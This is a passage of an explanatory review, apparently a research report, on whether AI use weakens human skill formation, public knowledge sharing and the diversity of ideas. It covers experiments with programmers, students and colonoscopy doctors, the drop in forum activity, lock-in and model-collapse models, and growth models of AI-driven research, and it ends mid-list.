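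These are rough illustrations, which leave out any new junior jobs and any boost AI gives to innovation. Ide also considers AI assistants that give beginners expert advice. These assistants replace some of the lost training, but they can also make beginners less keen to learn by experience.

In a later version of the paper, growth slows even if every novice still finds a job. The best experts automate and hire fewer beginners, so more beginners learn from weaker mentors and the best methods spread more slowly. That version also includes a more hopeful case, in which technology creates new tasks for beginners and growth speeds up. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found in payroll records that firms were hiring fewer young people in jobs exposed to AI. This fits the worrying case better, but the records don't show who trains the young people who go elsewhere.

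Ide's model is the only one in this section that ends in economic stagnation, and it does so because it treats people as the only source of new ideas. But Ide's own figures imply a severe slowdown, not a stall. If machines took over every entry-level task, the formula implies that annual growth would fall by about 1.4 percentage points, to about 0.6%. With those values, people's own new ideas are enough to keep the economy growing after apprenticeship has disappeared. Growth would stop completely only if people had far fewer new ideas and machines contributed none.

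## Is AI use already weakening learning and narrowing research?

Ide and Acemoglu and colleagues both assume in their models that people learn less when machines do part of their work. Experiments can test that assumption within an hour or a semester. A whole community's knowledge and the pace of research take years to decline, and the early signs are indirect, such as people posting fewer questions on public forums.

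### Programmers learning a new tool

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) gave 52 programmers up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio, a Python library none had used. Half had a chat assistant that could write all the code. Everyone then took a 27-point quiz without AI, and the group that had used the assistant scored about 4 points lower. The gap was widest on questions about debugging (working out why code fails), a skill people also need when they supervise AI. The programmers without AI had run into more errors and had to fix them alone.

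The assistant did not make its users significantly faster on average, partly because some of them spent up to 11 minutes writing queries. Everyone who had the assistant finished both tasks, while four people in the other group did not. The study used GPT-4o, which is now an old model. Shen and Tamkin expect newer agents to harm learning more because they need fewer instructions, and writing a question makes people think about the problem.

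Results varied a lot with how people used the assistant. Four participants who only pasted in its code finished fastest, in 19.5 minutes on average, and scored 39% on the quiz. Seven who asked only about concepts and fixed their own errors took 22 minutes and scored 65%. Four who kept asking the AI to check or repair their code took 31 minutes and scored 24%. These groups are tiny, and people chose their own approach, so those who asked about concepts may have scored higher because they were more curious. The quiz came straight after the tasks, so it didn't measure what anyone would remember a month later.

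The pilot studies suggest that using AI has become a strong habit. In the first, 35% of participants supposed to work without AI used it anyway, and about 25% still did so in the second, after explicit warnings. Shen and Tamkin had to switch to another recruitment platform and check screen recordings to get a control group that followed the rules.

*The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (2026) reports a similar trade-off in an experiment with at most 35 participants. Developers worked faster with AI but were then slower at tasks that required understanding the code, such as finding bugs. They generally knew they understood generated code less well, which should make the problem easier to manage.

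Over longer periods, the effect may depend on the kind of learner. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a website for programming practice and contests, from 2018 to 2025. One pattern in users' practice records was associated with slower skill growth among most users, but not among those on the rosters of two elite contests. The paper suggests that contests without AI admit people who use AI to support their practice and exclude those who use it as a substitute. This is plausible, but users were not randomly assigned to practise in different ways, and elite programmers differ from others in many ways besides their AI use.

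### Fractions, word problems and essays

The largest of these studies, *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026), tested much simpler skills. It included three randomised experiments, two on fractions and one on reading comprehension, with 1,222 people in total. In the first, some participants solved 12 fraction problems with GPT-5 available in a sidebar. The researchers then removed it without warning and set three more problems. People who had used the AI solved 57% of these and skipped 20%, while the control group solved 74% and skipped 11%.

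Much of that gap may come from a design flaw. The researchers excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but people with AI could pass this test without knowing any mathematics. The test excluded 43 of 163 people from the control group and only 6 of 191 from the AI group, which left more weak participants in the AI group.

The second experiment fixed this by testing everyone before the AI was available. The AI group solved 71% of the problems and the control group solved 77%, so the gap shrank from 17 percentage points to 6. That gap was still statistically significant, but the difference in skipped problems was not. The evidence that AI makes people give up is therefore weaker than the paper's title suggests.

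Most people in the AI group said they had used it mainly to get answers. These people solved 65% of the final problems, compared with 76% for those who had asked for hints, although the two sets of people had done about equally well beforehand. Participants were paid the same however many problems they solved, so those who had just been given answers had little reason to start working problems out themselves. A student facing an exam might try harder.

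*Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) avoids that problem by using records of real coursework from an online mathematics platform. It compared word problems, which students can paste into a chatbot, with problems based on graphs, which were harder to enter. After ChatGPT came out, the time students spent on unsupervised word problems fell by about 1.1% a quarter relative to graph problems, and by 11.6% in total. There was no such fall in supervised assessments, where students could not easily use AI, so it is unlikely that students had simply become faster or less motivated in general.

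The best-known study in this area, by Kosmyna and colleagues, is also one of the weakest. It recorded the brain activity of 54 people while they wrote essays with a chatbot, a search engine or no tools. Eighteen returned for a fourth session, in which those who had used the chatbot wrote without it and those who had used no tools wrote with it. Of the three original groups, the chatbot group showed the weakest connections between brain regions, felt the least ownership of their essays and were worst at quoting from them. Kosmyna and colleagues called this an accumulation of "cognitive debt".

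Stanković, Hirche and colleagues (2026), in *Comment on: Your Brain on ChatGPT*, estimate that such a design needs about 159 participants. They also point out that the original researchers ran up to 1,000 statistical tests on the brain data without making clear how they corrected for this. With that many tests, some differences will look significant by chance. The original study also contradicts itself, saying in one place that former chatbot users quoted their essays more accurately than the other group in the last session, and in another that they did so less accurately.

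The results are also hard to interpret. Weaker connectivity can reflect a change of strategy or attention, and reciting a sentence is a poor measure of understanding it. Stanković and colleagues add that the search-engine group quoted about as well as the group without tools, which doesn't fit the idea that more delegation always means more cognitive debt. The study is reasonable, if not very surprising, evidence that people remember less of a text they did not fully write, but it provides little evidence of lasting harm to their ability to think.

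### Doctors after the AI is switched off

Doctors are a harder test for skill loss, because they already have the skill and use it every day. In a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to look for growths in the bowel that could become cancerous, such as adenomas, and AI can mark suspicious spots on the screen. Budzyń and colleagues found in 2025 that doctors who had routinely used such a system became worse at working without it. The share of unassisted examinations in which they found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4% to 22.4%.

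*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in diagnosis, treats this result as a signal that needs confirmation, because the study compared periods before and after the introduction of AI without a randomised control group. Detection could have fallen because the later patients had fewer growths, even if the doctors were as good as before.

A Norwegian trial found no such decline. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after they used AI, and recorded how often each doctor found at least one growth of 5 millimetres or more.

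| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less experienced doctors (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced doctors (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

AI helped the less experienced doctors while they had it. They seemed to keep some of the gain afterwards, but it disappeared when the researchers adjusted for which doctor had performed each examination, so there was no sign that these doctors had learned from the AI or lost skill. Three of the seven performed 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase, which makes the result for this group imprecise. For all 13 doctors together, however, the trial's margin of error nearly rules out a decline as large as the one Budzyń and colleagues found, although the two studies counted different kinds of growths. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, a commentary on another colonoscopy study, also calls that study's results reassuring.

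The Norwegian doctors used AI for only about 70 to 310 examinations each, so the trial can't rule out a loss after ten years. Spotting growths is also a narrow visual skill. A doctor could stay good at it while losing the habit of reading about the disease, or the other way round.

### Only 52 causal studies

There are many studies of AI and students, but most can't show what effects AI has. In AI Hub for Education's *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12* (2026), a November review from Stanford University, Walker, Fesler and colleagues drew on 1,686 papers and found only 52 that met their standard for strong causal evidence. Many of the others are surveys or descriptions that were not designed to test cause and effect. But of the 868 papers added for the latest update, 201 used a randomised trial or a similar design, and only 32 of these met the standard. An AI model screened the papers first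 and may have discarded some good studies.

In a review, Walker and colleagues conclude that students are more likely to learn when AI explains material or guides their practice than when it does their work, although neither use helps consistently. Brazilian undergraduates who prepared a presentation with AI finished sooner but did worse on a surprise test. American college students who used chatbots to study unfamiliar material did better on later tests without AI. Some gains lasted three days to a week, but the reviewers found no evidence on whether they last longer. Most of the new studies were in higher education rather than schools.

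More optimistic summaries of the research deserve suspicion. *39 meta-analyses, 39 positive findings* (Barshay, 2026) reports on an audit of studies that pool earlier research on AI in education. All 39 reached a favourable conclusion, and the audit found serious flaws that peer review had missed. The experiments with programmers and the better trials with students are more convincing and consistent with each other. They suggest that people learn less from a task when AI does it for them, but can avoid the loss if they use AI to understand the task.

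### Questions that nobody posts

A student who learns less mainly harms herself, but shared knowledge suffers when people also stop passing on what they work out. The clearest sign of this is that activity on Stack Overflow fell by about a quarter in the six months after ChatGPT appeared. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues (2024) measured that drop relative to similar forums that ChatGPT should have affected less, including some used mainly in countries that restricted access to it. Kallel and El Louadi note that the decline has continued.

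Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues found that experienced users cut their posts about as much as new users did, and that the average quality of posts, judged by users' votes, did not change. So good contributions disappeared along with poor ones. The public would have lost little if only beginners' repetitive questions had disappeared, because the answers were already online.

Wikipedia shows a milder version of the same pattern. *Wikipedia Contributions in the Wake of ChatGPT* (Lyu et al., 2025) compared articles that resembled what ChatGPT could write with articles that did not. Among new and popular articles, those that resembled ChatGPT's writing lost more views and edits after its release. This suggests that people selectively stopped using and improving pages that AI could replace. However, the comparison can't show whether editors left Wikipedia or moved to other articles, which might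 need their help more.

Knowledge may also have moved out of public view instead of disappearing. A programmer who solves a problem with a chatbot still has the solution, and may record it in her company's internal documentation. But a stranger with the same problem can no longer find it by searching the web. In the knowledge-collapse model, people inherit only what their community has pooled, so private knowledge is nearly equivalent to lost knowledge.

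Chatbots could become a new way of pooling knowledge. If an AI company trains its next model on a programmer's conversation with a chatbot, other people with the same problem may get the solution, and faster than on a forum. The fall in public posts would then be a poor measure of the fall in shared knowledge. A better measure would be how quickly people find reliable solutions to new problems, such as a bug in software released last month. But the company would control what gets passed on, and users would get answers without the discussion in which other programmers pointed out when a solution would fail.

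### More papers on fewer topics

Scientists have strong career reasons to keep publishing what they learn, so the worry in their case is that AI changes what they choose to study. *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, 2024) analysed 41.3 million papers published in six natural sciences between 1980 and 2025. The team trained a language model to recognise papers that used AI and found about 311,000, or 0.75% of the total.

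Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers a year as those who did not, and received nearly five times as many citations. The AI users who went on to lead research projects did so 1.37 years sooner. Part of this advantage may come from the kind of scientist who adopts AI, but the advantage remained when the researchers compared scientists with similar early careers.

Hao and colleagues measured the range of topics the papers covered using software that represents each paper as a point in space, with papers on similar subjects close together. Samples of AI papers covered a range about 4.6% narrower than equally large samples of other papers, probably because AI works best where there is plenty of data and so draws scientists to the same data-rich problems. Papers that cited the same AI study cited one another 22% less often than papers that cited the same non-AI study.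 This suggests that more scientists were working on the same popular topics without building on each other's results.

The study doesn't show that science as a whole has become narrower, because it only compares AI papers with other papers. Adding a slightly narrower set of papers to a broad one doesn't reduce the range of topics they cover together. Science would narrow only if scientists abandoned other topics to work with AI, which the comparison can't show. AI papers made up less than 1% of the total, so any such effect must have been small for most of the period. Most of the data also predate large language models, which scientists can use on almost any subject, including those with little data. Hao and colleagues say they can't fully establish causation.

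Teams that used AI also had fewer junior scientists, a less publicised result that bears more directly on the loss of apprentices Ide describes. They averaged 1.99 people who had not yet led a project, compared with 2.89 in other teams. The difference in established scientists was much smaller, at 3.58 compared with 4.01. This may be because projects that suit AI have always needed fewer people at the laboratory bench. But if AI is the cause, fewer beginners are learning to do research by working with experts, even though those who use AI advance faster.

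Language models have made the increase in output much more visible. *Scientific production in the era of large language models* (Kusumegi et al., 2025) looked for signs of AI-written text in papers on three preprint servers, where scientists post work before a journal has reviewed it. After scientists started using language models, their output rose by about a third on one server and by more than half on the other two. The gains were especially large for scientists who were probably not native English speakers. AI-assisted search also led people to more varied sources, which is some evidence that AI doesn't always narrow research.

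The same study found that sophisticated prose used to be associated with better papers, but among AI-assisted papers it was associated with a lower chance of publication in a journal. Editors and reviewers therefore can no longer rely on writing quality to judge papers quickly, at a time when they have more of them to review.

On 1 October 2026, the preprint server arXiv responded to the rise in submissions by limiting each submitter to two papers a month. Submissions had roughly doubled within two years, to 40,363 in September, and moderators were seeing many slight papers on narrow subjects. arXiv's announcement, *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, described the cap as a stopgap. Times Higher Education reported that submissions still reached a record 42,152 in October. Since the cap stops only the most prolific submitters, this suggests that many people were each posting a little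 more.

### Production without progress

The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan argue that AI could slow science down, even if it helps scientists publish more papers. They point out that the number of papers published each year rose roughly 500-fold between 1900 and 2015, while the available measures of progress stayed level or fell. They conclude that the number of papers is not what limits progress. Scientists have limited time to read new work, and universities and funders reward them for publishing often. If AI makes papers easier to write, important ideas may become harder to notice.

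Their other concern is that AI can make accurate predictions without explaining anything. Ancient astronomers who believed that the planets circled the Earth could predict their positions fairly well by adding more small circles to the orbits. A good AI model might have improved those predictions and so helped the wrong theory survive. Today, a model that predicts which patients will respond to a drug could reduce the pressure to find out why.

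The argument depends heavily on how to measure progress. One of its main pieces of evidence is a "disruption index", which measures whether papers that cite a discovery stop citing the work before it. The index has fallen for decades, which suggests that new papers increasingly extend old ideas instead of replacing them. Critics attribute the fall largely to faulty data. Some old papers have no references in the database, so they count as completely disruptive, and the original analysis did not show them. Kapoor and Narayanan find the response from the index's defenders broadly convincing, but they treat the result as preliminary and also rely on several other measures.

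A deeper objection is that nobody knows how fast science would have progressed with fewer papers. If the easy discoveries came first, each new one takes more work, and a 500-fold increase in papers may have kept progress steady. In that case, an AI that multiplies output could help keep it steady for longer. The argument about bottlenecks is also weaker in fields such as mathematics, where a computer can check AI's discoveries. People don't have to read a proof to know that it is correct, although they still have to read it to learn from it.

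Many young mathematicians already doubt that the field will need them. Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff (2026), in *Early Career Researcher Responses to AI in Math*, surveyed 268 graduate students and postdoctoral researchers at nearly 60 institutions. About 70% said that their chance of staying in academic mathematics had fallen in the previous couple of months. The survey measured expectations rather than departures, and some respondents may change their minds. But the anticipatory disinvestment that Kulveit and colleagues describe would begin this way, with people giving up on a skill because of what they expect AI to do. The field could then keep producing theorems that fewer people understand.

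### From lost practice to lost knowledge

In the knowledge-collapse model, AI advice first reduces people's effort, which then reduces what they add to shared knowledge. The experiments suggest that delegation reduces effort and learning, at least for beginners and over short periods. Evidence from Stack Overflow and, more weakly, from Wikipedia suggests that people also share less in public. No study has measured whether total human knowledge in any field has fallen as a result. Nor has any study tested whether people make less effort because their community knows less, which is the link that would turn a decline into a collapse.

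This gap has a practical cause. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) explains that companies' records cover millions of people but show only how those people use skills they already have. Controlled studies can measure whether people acquire new skills, but only in small groups. A firm's output might rise every year while its junior staff learned less and less, and the firm would have no record of the change until its senior staff retired.

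The effort elasticity is also still unmeasured. It is hard to infer from the data on mathematics homework, which show how much less time students spent but not how much less they thought they had to gain from the work. If the 11.6% fall in time spent on word problems is a fair measure of the fall in effort, and ChatGPT reduced the reward for practising by 5%, the elasticity would be about 2.4, below the threshold of 4 for a trap. If ChatGPT reduced the reward by only 2%, the elasticity would be about 6, well above the threshold.

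## Could people and AI models lock each other into the same ideas?

Even if people kept studying and publishing as much as before, they could end up thinking more alike. AI companies train models on what people write and on which answers people prefer. People then ask the models for advice and write down some of what they learn, and the companies train the next models on that text. An opinion can go round this loop many times, and each time a model repeats it, the repetition looks like independent support for it. The loop could preserve the ideas people already hold, unlike cultural selection by AI, which would change which ideas spread.

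The loop can run even if people write every word themselves. *RAG Collapse* (2026) gives the example of a writer who asks ChatGPT for a list of the best films and then writes her own article about them. AI-text detectors would not flag the article, even though its substance came from ChatGPT. So a company that carefully removed AI-written text from its training data could still train its next model on the previous model's opinions.

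### How careful people can lock in a mistake

*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) argues that this loop could entrench people's beliefs, including false ones. In its formal model, a group of people and one AI try to estimate an unknown number. Each person makes a new, slightly inaccurate measurement every round and averages it with her earlier ones. She also hears the AI's estimate, which is based on what everyone believed before. She then combines her average with the AI's estimate using Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating beliefs, which here gives more weight to whichever seems more precise.

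This would be the right way to reason if the AI were an independent source. But its estimate already contains her own earlier measurements, so she counts them twice and becomes too confident. The AI then learns from her inflated confidence and passes it on to everyone else, who count the same evidence again. The group locks in a false belief if

(N − 1)λ₁λ₂ > 1

- N is the number of participants including the AI, so N − 1 is the number of people.
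- λ₁ is how much the AI trusts each person. At 1 it takes her stated confidence at face value, and at 0.1 it discounts it to a tenth.
- λ₂ is how much each person trusts the AI, on the same scale.

The left-hand side measures how strongly the loop amplifies confidence. If it is 1 or less, the group is certain to reach the truth eventually, and if it is more than 1, the group is certain not to. With 100 people, trust of just over 0.1 in each direction is enough for lock-in.

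A simplified example treats the people as a single group. Suppose some gardeners want to know how many days a new seed takes to sprout. Their first trial is wrong by 10 days, and every later trial is exactly right. Each round, they average all their trials so far, then combine that average with the answer of a model trained on their previous answer. If they thought their previous answer was as reliable as four trials, they give the model's answer the weight of 4g trials, where g is the strength of the feedback.

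| Feedback (g) | Error after 1 round | After 2 rounds | After 10 rounds | After 100 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no model) | 10 days | 5 | 1 | 0.1 |
| 0.5 | 10 days | 6 | 1.1 | 0.1 |
| 1 | 10 days | 6.7 | 1.8 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 10 days | 7.5 | 5 | 5 |

In this example, the share of the first error that survives is 1 − 1/g. When g is 2, half of the error is permanent. By the tenth round, the gardeners treat their answer as if it rested on about 2,000 trials, although they have run only ten, so another correct trial barely changes it. When g is 1.1, just above the threshold, about 9% of the error survives, so the group is certain to miss the truth but can still end up close to it.

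It is unclear whether real chatbots exceed the threshold. With a million users, trust of just over 0.001 in each direction would be enough for lock-in. But Qiu and colleagues note that people tend to give each opinion less weight as a group grows, so a poll of five million strangers may sway someone less than a talk with five friends. If an AI gave all its users together no more weight than one person, the number of users wouldn't matter, and lock-in would require people to trust the AI more than themselves. Fact-checking and AI abilities that don't come from people would also work against lock-in.

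### A hundred simulated users

Qiu and colleagues also simulated the loop with opinions instead of numbers. They had GPT-4.1 Nano, a small language model, play 100 people with views on four questions from a Reddit debating forum, such as whether population decline is good for future generations. The same model played an authority that read all their opinions and gave them a combined view. On every question the group converged towards an extreme, at around 0.1 or 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1.

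The convergence is unsurprising, because the researchers told the simulated people how much to trust the authority and gave them no new evidence. The move to an extreme, rather than to the middle, is harder to explain. One language model played every part, so the move might reflect a tendency of that model, which makes the simulation weak evidence of what real users would do.

### A year of ChatGPT conversations

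Qiu and colleagues looked for evidence about real users in WildChat, a collection of 837,989 conversations that 167,062 people had with OpenAI's models through a third-party website over about a year. They extracted the concepts in these conversations and arranged them in a tree, with related concepts on nearby branches. They counted a set of concepts as diverse if two picked at random tended to be far apart on the tree. Their main analysis covers the 2.5% of concepts most closely related to morality, politics or religion.

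On this measure, the diversity of what people wrote fell over the year in conversations with GPT-4 but rose in those with GPT-3.5 Turbo. The stronger result is that the trend in diversity turned downwards on all three dates when the website switched to a new version of one of these models. Other measures mostly agreed, though they were mixed for one update. When the researchers followed the most active 1% of users and adjusted for other differences, every measure pointed to a lasting drop after updates, but only two of the six results were statistically significant, and the main result was not among them.

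The timing makes slow changes, such as ChatGPT's growing popularity, an unlikely explanation. But an update can change a model's skills, its style and what it refuses to discuss all at once. If a new version refused more political questions, users might raise fewer political subjects, even if OpenAI hadn't trained it on any new human writing. Qiu and colleagues say they aren't certain why the drops occurred.

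The study also measures which subjects people raise, not what they believe about them. Two users who ask about abortion make the conversations look less diverse, even if they hold opposite views. The data are consistent with the loop, but they don't show that the loop caused the drops or that anyone adopted a false belief.

An AI company could test whether its model changes users' ideas by giving a new version to randomly chosen users. Outside researchers could run a similar test with a browser extension that alters a chatbot's answers. To test whether users' ideas also shape the model and then return to users, a company would also have to compare models that had learned from recent users with otherwise identical models that had not.

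### Cheap answers from the middle

The range of ideas could also narrow without anybody counting evidence twice. In Peterson's *AI and the Problem of Knowledge Collapse*, first posted in 2024, 25 simulated people repeatedly choose whether to learn in the traditional way, more cheaply from AI, or not at all. Traditional learning, such as a search through an archive, can turn up any idea, however rare. Peterson assumes that the AI supplies only ideas within three-quarters of a standard deviation of the average. Public knowledge consists of the 100 most recent things people have learned.

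Peterson measures the gap between public knowledge and the truth on a scale from 0 (a perfect match) to 1 (no overlap). The gap is 0.09 if AI is no cheaper than traditional learning, 0.22 if it is 20% cheaper and 0.40 if it is 50% cheaper. The gap is smaller when people quickly notice that rare ideas have become more valuable. AI does little harm if it leaves out only the very rarest ideas.

The narrowing keeps getting worse only if new generations assume that the ideas they inherit are the only possible ones, and so never look beyond them. Otherwise, public knowledge loses its rarest ideas and then stays stable. One of Peterson's historical examples is Aristarchus, who proposed in the third century BC that the Earth goes round the Sun. Later astronomers might have reconsidered the idea sooner if people had not neglected his works.

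How much AI narrows ideas therefore depends on how much real models leave out. Wright, Masud and colleagues (2025), in *What and Whose Knowledge?*, gave 27 models released between late 2022 and 2025 200 differently worded requests about each of 155 topics, and measured the variety of claims in the answers. Variety generally increased over time in three of the four model families. But the first 40 pages of a Google search still scored about 19% higher for variety than GPT-5, the most varied model. Larger models gave less varied answers than smaller ones. For five of the eight countries tested, the answers reflected English Wikipedia more than Wikipedia in the local language.

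Access to search results made the models' answers more varied, though this benefit could disappear if AI-written pages took over the web. Variety is also an imperfect measure of knowledge, since a model that invented facts could score well. Most people also ask a question once rather than in 200 ways. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) are more pessimistic and worry that repeated exposure to similar answers could make people think alike. Both studies could be right, because models' answers can become more varied and still offer less variety than the web. *Narrowing the Horizon* (2026) adds that if most people learn through a few models, the companies that run them gain power over which issues the public considers important.

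### Model collapse

AI models can lose rare ideas too. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, showed that models trained on the output of earlier models first lose rare cases and can eventually produce text that barely resembles the original, an effect they called model collapse. Suppose that one word in every 10,000 that people write is "astrolabe", and a model writes 10,000 words to train its successor. There is a 37% chance that "astrolabe" never appears. If it doesn't, the successor can't learn the word from that text, and neither can any later model in the chain. In one of the paper's experiments, the ninth-generation model was given a passage about medieval church towers and wrote about jackrabbits with tails of different colours.

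Information from outside the loop can prevent collapse, and the simplest source is human writing. Le (2026), in *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?*, trained a series of very simple language models on Darwin's *On the Origin of Species*. When each model learned only from the previous one's output, 20% of the original range of rare words remained after 12 generations. Adding 10% fresh human text each time raised this to 49%, and adding 50% raised it to 86%. Keeping all the earlier text preserved the full range. Shumailov and colleagues likewise found only minor damage when they kept 10% of the original data.

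Curation can also add information, because whoever removes bad examples has information that the model lacks. In *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained an image model on 500 handwritten digits, then retrained it 40 times on its own pictures after a checker had removed the poor ones. Its digits looked about as good as those of a model trained on 60,000 real examples. In their mathematical analysis, though, a model retrained in this way eventually adopts the checker's errors. Curation can also speed up collapse if it favours typical examples. When Le kept only the text to which a model of human writing gave the highest probability, 2% of the rare words survived.

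When a computer can check the results, as with programs and proofs, a model can learn from its own successful attempts without relying on a biased curator. *Statistical Analysis of Synthetic Data with Verification* (2026) cites evidence that verified AI-generated data can sometimes train a model better than the full human-written dataset. Such checking helps much less with history or politics, where computers can't settle most disputes.

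Some theoretical results are more worrying. *Context Collapse* (2026) cites a proof that a model can stop improving even if only 0.1% of its training data is AI-generated. But that proof concerns data that nobody has filtered or verified. The growing variety that Wright and colleagues measured also suggests that AI companies had avoided a general collapse up to 2025.

### Who would keep finding things out?

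A loop can also accurately copy a claim that is no longer true. Le trained small language models on text about 2,000 fictional people who sometimes moved to another city. In one test, 40% of them moved between generations and 30% of each model's training text was new. Models that built on their predecessors' memory named a former city for 21% of the people, compared with at most 3% for models trained only on new text. Inheriting that memory was an advantage when nobody moved.

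Someone therefore has to keep finding out what has changed, but people may prefer to ask the AI. Le analyses this choice with a version of Rogers' paradox. In 1988, the anthropologist Alan Rogers modelled how copying others can spread through a population without making it better off. In Le's version, most people investigate for themselves at first, so the AI learns from good information and more people start asking it. Its training data then fill up with copied and outdated answers, until asking the AI is no better than investigating.

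If investigating takes effort equal to 30% of the value of a correct answer, the AI ends up right 70% of the time, and people are no better off than before it existed. If 5% of facts change between one model and the next, about 12% of the training text must come from people who investigated to keep it that accurate. People do gain overall if investigating is harder for some than for others, and the benefit goes to those who find it hardest.

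This is a better outcome than the knowledge collapse that Acemoglu and colleagues describe, because an AI that gets worse gives people a reason to investigate again, provided they notice. *Revisiting Rogers' Paradox in the Context of Human-AI Interaction* (2025) considers another danger, that relying on AI weakens people's ability to learn. In Le's model, that would make investigating harder and so leave the AI less accurate.

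If checking an answer uses up only 5% of its value, and people investigate only when the answer is wrong, their average benefit rises from 70% to 93% of the value of a correct answer. Le has not tested this with real users, but it gives AI companies a good reason to link answers to sources that people can easily check.

### Agreement and invention

Fixed beliefs need not stop technological progress, despite the subtitle of Qiu and colleagues' paper, "Stagnation by Algorithm". A society that agreed about religion and politics could still build better batteries. European scholars placed the Earth at the centre of the universe for well over a thousand years, and people still invented spectacles and the printing press in that time.

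Experiments can also break agreement about facts. The gardeners stay wrong because they give the model's borrowed confidence more weight than their own trials, but an engineer whose bridge has collapsed is unlikely to give much weight to a chatbot's assurance that the design was safe. Moral beliefs have no equivalent test, so a society could lock in a harmful value, such as the acceptance of slavery, while its technology kept advancing.

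Locked-in ideas could slow discovery if they determined which experiments were run. Qiu and colleagues worry that researchers and reviewers could both rely on language models and so entrench the models' biases. A chemist with an unfashionable theory might then never get funding for the experiment that would prove her right. But one funder with different tastes could still pay for it, and a successful result would give others a reason to follow. For progress to stall, nearly every funder, company and laboratory in the world would have to keep rejecting the same promising experiments.

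## If AI does the research, would progress continue without people?

Whatever a funder's priorities, people have always had to run the experiments, so economists have treated human research as the main source of technological progress. If AI could do all of the research, discovery might speed up while people learned less and lost influence. If AI could do only part of it, the pace of progress would depend on the work left for people.

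### Effort, ideas and growth

In the standard model, which the economist Charles Jones developed in the 1990s, new ideas depend on research effort and on what people already know:

New ideas per year = k × R^λ × A^φ

- R is research effort, such as the number of researchers.
- A is the stock of existing ideas, and k is a constant.
- λ sets how much discovery increases with effort. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make twice as many discoveries. If it is 0.5, they make only 41% more, because they duplicate some of each other's work.
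- φ sets how existing ideas affect the search for new ones. It is positive if old discoveries make new ones easier, as the microscope did in biology, and negative if researchers make the easy discoveries first and leave the hard ones.

If effort grows at a steady rate n, and φ is below 1, growth in ideas eventually settles at

Growth in ideas = λn/(1 − φ)

Suppose λ is 1, φ is −2 and effort grows by 3% a year. The stock of ideas then grows by 3% divided by 3, or 1% a year. Discovery gets harder so quickly in this example that each time the stock doubles, it takes eight times as much effort to keep it growing at the same percentage rate.

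*AI in Science* (Agrawal, McHale and Oettl, 2025) uses an older form of the model that goes back to the economist Paul Romer. It sets both λ and φ to 1, so a fixed number of scientists can keep ideas growing at the same rate forever. Jones's version seems to fit history better, because the available measures of progress have not kept pace with the growth in scientific papers.

### From human to AI researchers

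The table shows how growth in ideas changes from a starting rate of 1% a year, with λ at 1 and φ at −2. In the last row, every discovery also needs a fixed amount of human work, and there are only enough people for three times as many discoveries as today.

| Research effort | Growth after 10 years | After 100 years | Long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| People's effort grows 3% a year | 1% | 1% | 1% |
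| People's effort stays constant | 0.8% | 0.25% | Fades to zero |
| People's effort shrinks 3% a year | 0.6% | 0.03% | Fades to zero |
| AI replaces researchers and its effort grows 30% a year | 6.9% | 10% | 10% |
| AI effort grows 30% a year, but each discovery needs human work | 2.4% | 0.8% | Fades to zero |

Growth fades to zero in three of these cases, but only the one where human effort shrinks is clearly a stall. With constant human effort, researchers would still make about 40% as many discoveries a year after a century as they do now. With the human bottleneck, yearly discoveries would stay at three times today's level indefinitely, and growth would fade in percentage terms only because the stock of ideas keeps getting larger. If human effort shrank by 3% a year and nothing replaced it, yearly discoveries would fall by about 97% within a century. The stock of ideas would never grow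 by more than another 26%, about as much as it now gains in 23 years.

The bottleneck also has to stay fixed. If better tools reduced the human work per discovery by 5% a year, ideas could keep growing by about 5% a year with the same number of people.

AI effort could grow much faster than 30% a year. 新智元's *谷歌官宣3万字路线图* (2026), a Chinese news article, describes a report in which Google DeepMind imagines 1,000 human-level AI systems. If their number grew tenfold every year, there would be 100 million after five years. With the values in the table, tenfold annual growth in effort would eventually make the stock of ideas more than double every year. But copies of one model may well try the same approaches, which would lower λ, and if λ were 0.5, the stock would grow by about 47% a year.

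Discoveries about AI could also make each computer a better researcher. If every 1% rise in the stock of ideas made AI 1% more productive, growth in the 30% case would approach 15% instead of 10%. With the same feedback and a φ of zero or higher, growth would keep accelerating until something outside the formula, such as electricity, ran short. Nobody knows φ well enough to rule this out, and φ probably differs between fields.

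### Where people might still be needed

Agrawal and colleagues divide research into four stages: choosing a question, thinking of an idea, designing a way to test it, and testing it. Their model multiplies the productivities of the four stages to get overall productivity, so AI that doubled all four would make science 16 times as productive. It also implies that making the idea stage 100 times as productive would make science 100 times as productive, even if testing did not improve. That is too optimistic for a laboratory that can run only ten tests a year. A thousand extra ideas would help it mainly if the AI could pick out the ten best.

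The same researchers expect human judgement to stay important for about ten years, especially where there is little data to learn from. This is a working assumption, and they don't rule out that AI will eventually acquire such judgement. They would consider even a rise in long-run growth from 2% to 4% transformational. They place themselves between Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and Daron Acemoglu. Amodei predicted that AI could compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into 5 to 10, while Acemoglu expected AI to raise productivity by at most 0.66% over ten years. Acemoglu deliberately left out the possibility that AI changes how science works, so his estimate is of little use in judging whether discovery would continue without people.

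### What a stall would require

Discovery comes close to stopping in the table only when total research effort keeps shrinking. For that to last, three conditions have to hold at the same time:

- AI is good enough that people stop learning what they would need for research.
- AI can't do the research itself, or nobody permits it to.
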